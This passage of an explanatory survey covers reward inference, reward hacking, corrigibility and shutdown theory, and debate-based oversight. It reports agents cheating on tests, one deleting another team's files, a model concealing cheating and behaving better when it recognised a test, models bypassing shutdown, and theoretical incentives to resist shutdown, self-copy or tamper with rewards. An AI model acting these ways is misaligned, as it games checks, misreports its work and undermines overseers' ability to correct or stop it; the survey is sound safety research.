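*β* × (*Q*(protect) − *Q*(leave)) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

The assumption that *β* can't be negative rules out the anti-rational reading, so Nora must prefer to protect her queen. The AI still can't determine whether she cares a lot but is careless, or cares a little but is careful, because it can infer only the product of *β* and the difference.

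The model also fails when mistakes are systematic. If Nora overlooks distant bishops 90% of the time, the same formula gives −2.2, so the AI concludes that she likes losing her queen to bishops.

Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a small bias, chosen to do as much harm as possible, can make the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. But it also shows that, under some assumptions, the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so halving the model's error would halve this limit.

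Skalse and Abate (2024) objected in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this result depends on a technical condition that may not hold, and on a single reward function fitting the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They studied the three standard models of human behaviour, which assume that people are perfectly rational, Boltzmann-rational, or rational with a preference for varied behaviour. These models tolerate some kinds of error, but a slight mistake about how the environment works or how much a person discounts future rewards can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

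In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a much larger one further away. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

The AI can also be wrong about a person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in a flashy package because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. An AI that doesn't realise this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the AI mistakes the person's best available choice for the worst possible one, and its estimate of the reward function moves towards the opposite of the true one.

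So modest assumptions may be enough, but they have to be roughly right, and the AI can't check all of them by watching people.

### What different kinds of data reveal

Even if the AI has a perfect model of how people choose, it may need to observe them in more than one setting to learn what they want. Suppose a man presses the top button in a lift every morning, and the top floor has a gym. He might get one point of reward for being in the gym, or he might get 0.9 points for pressing the top button and not care where the lift goes. If he values a reward one step later at 90% of an immediate one, the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

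According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this kind of ambiguity remains however much data the AI has about one environment. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, then *r* predicts the same behaviour as

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − *γ* E[Φ(*s*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state, E means the average, *γ* is the discount factor (0.9 for the man in the lift), and Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Setting Φ to −1 in the gym and 0 everywhere else turns a reward for being in the gym into a reward for pressing the button.

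Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity is harmless if the AI acts in the same environment where it learned. An AI that presses the top button for the man will please him either way. But if he moves to a building with the gym in the basement, the AI might send him to the roof.

Watching him in the new building would settle the question. Rawat and Rust report that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant, but the AI must know how much people discount the future. In a toy problem from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), the AI watched two experts whose discount factors it didn't know. It could find a reward function to fit any pair of discount factors it tried, and about 40% of those reward functions worked badly on new tasks.

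The experts must also be very close to optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where two experts are approximately optimal for the exact opposite of their true reward function, even though their environments differ enough, in theory, to identify the true one. An AI that learned the reversed reward function would perform very badly in a third environment. So even an AI that assumes people are nearly rational can arrive at a milder form of the anti-rational reading.

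Several results from 2025 and 2026 use more realistic models of people. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning what they like, such as a new user of a film website. If the AI assumes only that the user's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which kind of film they like best and nothing more. A user who ends up watching only thrillers may like comedies almost as much or hate them. If the user instead becomes Boltzmann-rational, they will still choose a comedy now and then, and the AI can estimate how much they like each kind of film from how often they choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved limits on the error of these estimates.

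An AI that only observes people's choices can't detect some of their biases. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal on 80% of visits, but a customer appreciates only half of the good meals and none of the bad ones. She appreciates 40% of her meals, so she will make the same choices as an unbiased customer of a restaurant that serves a good meal on 40% of visits. Biechy, Li and colleagues proved in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) that an AI that sees only people's choices can't do better than guessing which of the two customers it is watching.

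They found a way to detect confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe. The AI arranges several bad meals in a row at the customer's favourite restaurant. An unbiased customer goes elsewhere, while a biased one keeps coming back. The test may fail for a fixed bias like the one above, and some customers would dislike being tested this way.

Developers who train chatbots usually have people's comparisons between answers rather than records of daily life. Suppose the score people give each answer varies around an average. Doubling all the averages and all the variation leaves the result of every comparison unchanged, so developers can't work out both from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that, if the scores follow a bell curve, developers can work out both by also asking two questions about each answer,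 such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that asking people for the best of three answers helps an AI learn which preferences tend to go together.

Another approach is to settle for a set of possible reward functions rather than a single one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several imperfect people who share a goal, with a stated limit on how imperfect each person is. Each person's behaviour rules out some reward functions, and the AI keeps the rest. But somebody has to supply the limits, which can't be worked out from the behaviour alone.

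### When the goal is only nearly right

All of these methods produce a proxy, a stand-in for what people really want, and optimising a proxy can backfire. For example, universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it can't happen. They call a proxy "hackable" if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

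proxy(*π*′) > proxy(*π*) but true(*π*′) < true(*π*)

where "proxy" and "true" are the average total rewards that a policy earns. If a proxy is unhackable, no change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true one.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms to clean, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy is unhackable. To gain a proxy point, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and the bedroom, and it can give up at most the kitchen in return.

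Now let the robot choose at random each day, with whatever probabilities it likes.

| | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% of days | Never | Every day | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| After | 50% of days | Never | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy reward has gone up, but the house is much dirtier. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any proxy, the proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls. If the robot can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score.

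This is because the total reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot does each thing. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, some trade, such as a little more attic for a lot less kitchen, must raise one sum and lower the other. A robot that can adjust its probabilities by small amounts in any direction can make that trade. Restricting the robot to policies that do well on the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness, doesn't help, because it can still make small adjustments.

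When the list of policies is finite, a safe proxy usually exists. Suppose the owner starts with the true reward and gradually lowers the reward for the kitchen from one point to zero. Among the eight fixed policies, this never puts a worse policy above a better one. At zero, some policies tie, such as cleaning the whole house and cleaning everything except the kitchen. The robot would prefer a dirty kitchen only if the reward fell below zero. The general proof works similarly, because a gradual change in the rewards has to make two policies tie before it can reverse their order.

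*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this result. Suppose the only policies are never cleaning the attic, cleaning it on half of days, and cleaning it every day. Any reward function that isn't constant ranks them in that order or in reverse, so no partly different proxy is safe. The theorem also needs the condition that the policies don't all lie on one line, as these do.

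The finite theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a developer still has to find it. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable even for the eight fixed policies, since it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A neural network stored on a computer also has a finite number of possible settings, so the theorem could in principle apply to it. But with so many policies to rank, a safe proxy might have to be almost identical to the true reward.

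Even an AI with the right reward function can prefer the worse of two plans if its model of how the world works is slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves this in a theorem similar to the previous one, but restricting the AI to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that the problem can be avoided. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead the AI can plan while keeping any such mistake small.

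### How bad can a good proxy be?

A hackable proxy may still be worth using. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never lead from one to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that is correlated with the true reward is hackable only if fully optimising it gives worse results than a policy the developers already have. The cleaning robot would pass that comparison, because if it fully optimised its proxy, it would clean the attic and bedroom every day and earn at least two points, compared with 1.4 before. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, its method for repairing a proxy with human feedback prevents hacking in this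 sense.

But a proxy that is right almost everywhere can lead to disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
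| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but if it is powerful enough to get the outcome it ranks highest, the trains will crash. With 20 switches, there are more than a million arrangements, and the AI could agree with people about all but one and still choose a crash. Cross and colleagues proved that if people regard no outcome as perfect, any test that tolerates even one disagreement will let through some AI that brings about the worst outcome. They didn't calculate how likely training is to produce such an AI.

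They suggest limiting how hard the AI optimises. A "quantilizer", which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the very best. If it picked from the top 1% of the million arrangements, it would choose the single overrated crash about once in 10,000 times, and otherwise an arrangement that people also rate highly. This would work less well if the AI overrated thousands of bad arrangements.

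### Do trained models exploit their proxies?

AI agents do cheat, although how often varies widely between models. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests agents in 25 scenarios where they can cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files did so by deleting 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

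The theorem about hackable proxies can't explain this variation, since almost every developer's proxy is hackable. How a company trains its models evidently makes a big difference. But low rates of cheating should be interpreted carefully, because the test is a proxy too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of a set of test tasks, compared with about 30% for the next best model. In one task, its rate fell from 34% to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also sometimes hid its cheating by claiming to have used different numbers from the ones in its code. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests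 that some of the improvement came from recognising tests.

### What a designer has to supply

Suppose that the dental practice wants its appointment assistant to learn from watching the receptionist, so that nobody has to write a page of rules. Its designers would need to supply several things that no amount of watching can provide:

- a reason to think that the receptionist usually gets closer to what she wants, and not further away;
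- a description of the mistakes she makes regularly, such as forgetting public holidays, so that the assistant doesn't copy them as preferences;
- what she knew and which slots she could have offered, since she can't have rejected a slot that her screen didn't show;
- how far ahead she plans, and examples from a second practice if the assistant will work in one;
- a limit on what the assistant may do with its conclusions, such as choosing from a short list of approved actions.

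The assistant could also stay uncertain about her goals and ask her, as in the "off-switch game", where an AI has a reason to let people switch it off because it is unsure what they want. It would still need some of these assumptions to interpret her answers.

Most of the list concerns the receptionist and the practice, so it would be much the same for a neural network as for any other kind of machine. A method for learning values can therefore work across AI designs, but it can't allow for every possible kind of person. If it did, it would have to allow for people who always do the opposite of what they want, and it couldn't learn anything about what anyone wants.

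## Is there a general design for an AI that accepts shutdown and correction?

An AI that learns its goals from people will get some wrong, because some of its assumptions about people will be wrong. These errors matter less if people can stop and correct the AI. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, looks like a better target for a general method than human values because it is much narrower. A designer can aim for it without settling ethics or knowing in advance which mistakes the AI will make.

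In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) described four things a corrigible AI does. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. And it makes sure that people can still correct it after it changes itself or builds other AIs.

They then studied a smaller problem, an AI that maximises a score and has a shutdown button. A good design would meet five criteria:

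- The AI shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It doesn't try to stop anyone from pressing it.
- It doesn't press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
- Any other AI it builds, and any new version of itself, also obeys the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The last criterion rules out an AI that meets the others by doing nothing.

### How many points for shutting down?

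Suppose Mickey's broom expects to earn 10 points by continuing its work. Mickey fits a button and gives the broom points for stopping when he presses it. If he gives it 3 points, the broom does better if he never presses the button, so it has a reason to hide the button. If he gives it 30 points, the broom does better if he presses it, so it might flood the room on purpose to make him press it. Soares and colleagues proved that an AI is willing to accept some loss to prevent its shutdown if the reward for shutting down is low enough, and to cause its shutdown if the reward is high enough.

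Some philosophers would accept the second problem, the AI's incentive to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose final goal is to shut down, so that if it ever escaped people's control it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The paper argues that the incentive to manipulate is not so serious.

A reward of exactly 10 points would remove both incentives, but only until the broom's prospects change. If somebody gives it a bigger bucket and it now expects 15 points, it has a reason to hide the button again. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) looked for a way to keep an AI indifferent. He imagined a person with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator unless it didn't care whether anyone used it.

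In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the AI takes an action *a*, sees whether somebody presses the button, and then acts again. Its score is

*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

Here *U*ₙ is the score for the normal goal, *U*ₛ is the score for shutting down properly, and *f* is a compensation payment:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

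The compensation makes the broom's average score the same whether or not Mickey presses the button, so the broom won't give up even a tiny amount of score to change the chance that he does. If he presses it, the broom shuts down, because its earlier actions have already fixed the compensation and it can still earn *U*ₛ by shutting down.

Unfortunately, the broom also gets compensation for making itself harder to stop. Suppose it can build a helper, and a helper without a button takes slightly less work to build. If Mickey presses the broom's button, that helper will keep going, which might lower *U*ₛ by 1,000 points, but the compensation rises by the same amount. The broom therefore loses nothing and saves a little work, so it will build the helper without a button, which breaks the fourth criterion.

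The formula also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose an AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[*U*ₙ | no press] is now 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An AI like this might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost. If it couldn't reach the button, it might plan to do something destructive after each loss so that people would press it.

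Even *U*ₛ is hard to write. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely might require the AI to keep running for days.

Holtman later designed a safety layer for score-maximising agents of any ability and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes" (*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, 2019). The agents have an incentive to protect the layer, but something strong enough could still break it.

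All of this work assumes an AI with a score that programmers can edit. A language model has no such score. Its developers could add the compensation to the reward they use in training, but training might not make that reward the model's goal.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the AI unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off.

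Suppose the robot is thinking of throwing away a box of papers. It believes there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to its owner, who wants the space, and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, because she needs the papers. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner always makes the right decision, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the robot whenever she needs the papers. So the robot asks.

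Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

| Owner's error rate | Act | Switch off | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 10% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 30% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The robot stops asking when *e* passes 3/7, or about 43%. It then switches itself off, which is safe but not very useful.

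A more confident robot is more dangerous because it takes less human error to make it act without asking. If it is 90% sure that the owner doesn't need the papers, throwing them away is worth 7 and asking is worth 9 − 11*e*, so it won't ask if her error rate *e* is above about 18%. If it is 99% sure, it won't ask if her error rate is above about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a completely certain robot has a reason to ask only if the human never makes a mistake. Sometimes people would want a machine not to defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

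The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it learns, which is fine only if it is learning the right thing. Soares and colleagues had already described an AI whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will collect evidence to find out. But it will resist programmers who want it to stop drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the questions its designers left open.

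Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot as unsure as possible about what its owner wants, because it then can't choose useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this difficulty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The robot may also avoid asking a perfectly rational owner if they know different things. Suppose it has looked inside the box and found only empty envelopes, while she can see only a label reading "Documents" and would tell it to stop. If it can't tell her what it found, it serves her better by not asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less.

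These results apply to an AI that already aims to do what is best for a person and treats that person's decisions as evidence of what is best. Developers who could reliably give a language model that aim would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

### Why ordinary preferences cause trouble

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, asked a broader question: what kinds of preferences would make any agent interfere with its off button? He proved three theorems about this in 2024. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions, which are roughly these:

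- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- The agent likes a higher chance of getting the better of two things.
- It doesn't mind swapping chances between things it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
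- It cares about what happens as a result of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

An agent that is indifferent between shutting down and continuing might leave the shutdown button alone, but Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a "knife edge". Suppose it is equally happy to write four pages and shut down today or write six and shut down tomorrow. If its preferences are "complete", any improvement to one option breaks the tie. If it could write seven pages by tomorrow, it would have a reason to resist shutdown today. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI agents, Thornley's theorems show that agents will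 often interfere with the button even when they have to give something up to do so.

Thorstad points out that the sixth assumption can be challenged, since an agent might object to interference with the button itself, not only to its consequences. Thornley agrees that developers should try to train this aversion, but doubts that they can rely on it. For example, the line between manipulating a user and satisfying one depends on what people want.

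Thorstad also compares an obedient agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting and drops it when told, even though it would rather eat it. The comparison shows that an agent can obey an order it would have preferred not to receive, but not that the agent will let people give the order. A dog may also learn to eat such things where its owner can't see.

The theorems don't depend on how an agent works, so they would apply to a language model whose choices met all six conditions. But nobody has shown that a language model's choices meet them, and those choices can change a great deal with the wording of a prompt.

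### An AI that doesn't care when it shuts down

Thornley's solution is to give up complete preferences. He calls everything an AI does until it shuts down a "trajectory", and proposes training AIs to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. An AI that likes paperclips would prefer making five in an hour to making four in an hour. But it would have no preference between making four in an hour and making any number in two hours.

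"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. Thornley gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint choc chip, but always picks mint choc chip over mint. No set of scores can describe these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint and mint choc chip, but mint choc chip would need a higher score than mint.

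Thornley argues that such an AI wouldn't resist shutdown at random. A competent AI, he says, is never certain how long it will run. Resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of each length, so the AI is choosing between sets of chances. He argues that it won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths, just as somebody with no favourite flavour won't bribe an ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel. He proves that, under these assumptions, the AI will satisfy this condition, which is called Neutrality.

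In one of his examples, an AI that wants only paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser compares the average number of paperclips it would get from each option and resists shutdown. A neutral AI compares the options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. The proposal is attractive as a general one because this works even though the AI's goal is badly wrong.

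The proof holds only if resisting shutdown makes the AI worse at pursuing its goal. But copying itself onto thousands of other computers might help an AI make more paperclips however long it runs, and also make it much harder to switch off. Neutrality gives the AI no reason to avoid copying itself in this case.

A neutral AI also won't give anything up to avoid shutdowns that people don't want, such as those caused by a flat battery. Thornley argues that such an AI can still be useful, but Thorstad thinks that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making AIs perform worse.

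### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developed a way to train such an agent. It plays the same small game many times. In each game it moves around a grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown, perhaps giving it time to reach a more valuable coin. Its reward in game *i* is

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

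Here *c* is the value of the coins it collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant *λ* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose that *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer one ten times in a row. In the eleventh game, a perfect long trajectory earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a perfect short one earns 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. It does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises the reward does this.

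The first tests of the method used simple agents in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard training algorithms. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing between two lengths with equal probability. Ordinary agents scored 0 with both algorithms, while agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score roughly 0.75. The new agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the new agents' randomness kept them from memorising the training grids.

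A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers wrote 2,048 multiple-choice questions about jobs such as drafting a policy memo. Each question offered a good and a bad result at the default shutdown time, and a good and a bad result with extra time before shutdown. Before training, Qwen gave the options with extra time an average probability of 99.5%, and Llama gave them 79%. After training, both models gave those options a probability close to 50% on new kinds of job and almost never chose the bad results.

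The more important test used questions unlike those in training. In one, a model is drafting a mayor's speech.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

A neutral model should not pay to change the chances. Across 500 such questions, training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions where paying was the most likely answer fell from more than half to less than 1%.

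This is evidence that the training carries over to a new kind of choice. But if an agent had a 30% chance of interfering each time and faced ten separate choices, it would interfere at least once about 97% of the time. Llama also became reluctant to affect its shutdown time even when doing so would have improved the result at every length. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training reduced the rate at which it chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. Answering a question about an imaginary speech is also very different from working on a real task with the power to resist.

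The speech also shows what the safety tax might look like. The neutral answer gives the mayor a worse speech on average, scoring 6.0 instead of 6.5. The study's measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it only compares results of the same length. The researchers plan to test the broader kind of usefulness later.

### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, returns to an AI that maximises a score, but builds the score from five parts. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks them in this order:

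1. Deferring to people, by proposing each action and waiting for an answer.
2. Keeping the off switch within people's reach.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding side effects that close off future options.
5. Doing the task.

The AI multiplies each part by a weight and adds up the results. In the simplest case, where task scores lie between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet the theorem's conditions. The AI scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 if it doesn't, so acting without permission lowers its total by 14 points. In return, it could gain at most 8 points for honesty, 3 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task, a total of 13. An AI that maximises the total will therefore always wait. Similar sums show that it will never lie or cause an avoidable side effect.

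Unlike the off-switch game, this design works no matter how confident the AI is or how bad the human's decisions are. But an AI that always obeys can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and a careless supervisor approves everything, so the AI takes the worse option. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi borrows conditions from *Human Control* (2023), including that a vigilant person stops the AI whenever its action looks worse than switching off. Someone who has to approve thousands of steps by a coding agent may not stay vigilant for long.

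A real AI would have to learn the five parts, and would make mistakes. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the weights above give

Pr(failure) ≤ (7/3) × (*ε*₁ + 4*ε*₂)

where *ε*₁ is how far the AI's average total falls short of the best possible and *ε*₂ is the largest error in the total it has learned. If *ε*₁ is 0 and *ε*₂ is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 9%. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem needs the limit to hold in every possible situation. A neural network can be very accurate on average and badly wrong in an unusual case.

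The guarantee gets much weaker over several steps. In the simplest case, the proof requires an AI that values a reward one step later at less than a third of an immediate one, unless designers cap the rewards. If the AI values the later reward at 30% of the immediate one and takes ten steps, the upper limit on its chance of failure includes a factor of about 73,000, so the errors would have to be tiny for the limit to be useful.

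Nayebi also proves that an AI that maximises a single stream of reward will tamper with that stream if it can replace all later rewards with a larger one. Nayebi's design adds its five parts into a single total, so it seems to need separate protection against tampering.

If an attacker rewrites the AI, the new version may not be corrigible. Using an argument like the ones behind Rice's theorem, Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every AI and environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules. Nayebi then claims that a fast randomised check is possible if inspectors check only a limited number of steps. This claim seems too strong as stated, because the check must determine whether the chance of failure is exactly zero, and that can be as hard as it was for the AI that Yao built from a logical formula.

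Nayebi suggests that developers could apply the design to language models with existing tools, such as tests of factual accuracy for the third part. These tools would be proxies, and a model that scored well on them in training wouldn't necessarily have learned to maximise the total. The theorem would cover the model only if its behaviour came close to maximising the true total.

### Do trained models accept shutdown?

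Experiments on whether language models accept shutdown have had mixed results. In a study discussed by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown in 88–95% of trials. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over any other.

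Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained exactly how to comply. This suggests that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions rather than a lasting goal of staying on. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on, so the study is weak evidence about what an AI would do in a catastrophe.

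Christiano is hopeful that training can make corrigibility stable. If developers reward an AI for deferring to people, it may become corrigible enough to help them find and fix its remaining faults, so they wouldn't have to get the AI exactly right at first. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures instead that AIs will usually settle on fixed goals, which would give them a reason to resist correction. It acknowledges that no result yet shows which view is right.

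## Can a weaker judge obtain guarantees about a stronger system?

An AI that accepts correction is safer only if someone notices what needs correcting. Noticing problems gets harder as AI systems take on work their supervisors can't check, such as a proof thousands of pages long. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable systems.

The method with the most developed theory is debate, in which one AI points out another's mistakes to a human judge. The judge rules on one answer at a time without looking inside either AI, which avoids the difficulty of verifying a whole network. Theorems about debate therefore don't depend on how the AIs work, which makes them candidates for a general solution.

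### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question. A human decides which AI said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16, and the judge has time to do a few additions and check whether one number is prime. The right answer is 6, but Alice claims 7. In each round she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

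| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Her counts have to add up, so a false total forces her to give a false count for at least one of the two halves. Bob can follow the false counts down to a single number. If she had claimed 6, she could have told the truth in every round, and Bob would have had nothing to challenge. With a trillion numbers, the debate would take 40 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

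Irving and colleagues describe the power of this game using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose the judge is a computer program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Working alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI gives it an answer to check, it can solve those in NP. With a debate, it can solve those in PSPACE, which are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an extremely long time. Examples include counting primes and working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves.

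The proof uses the fact that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … : a quick check of *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … succeeds

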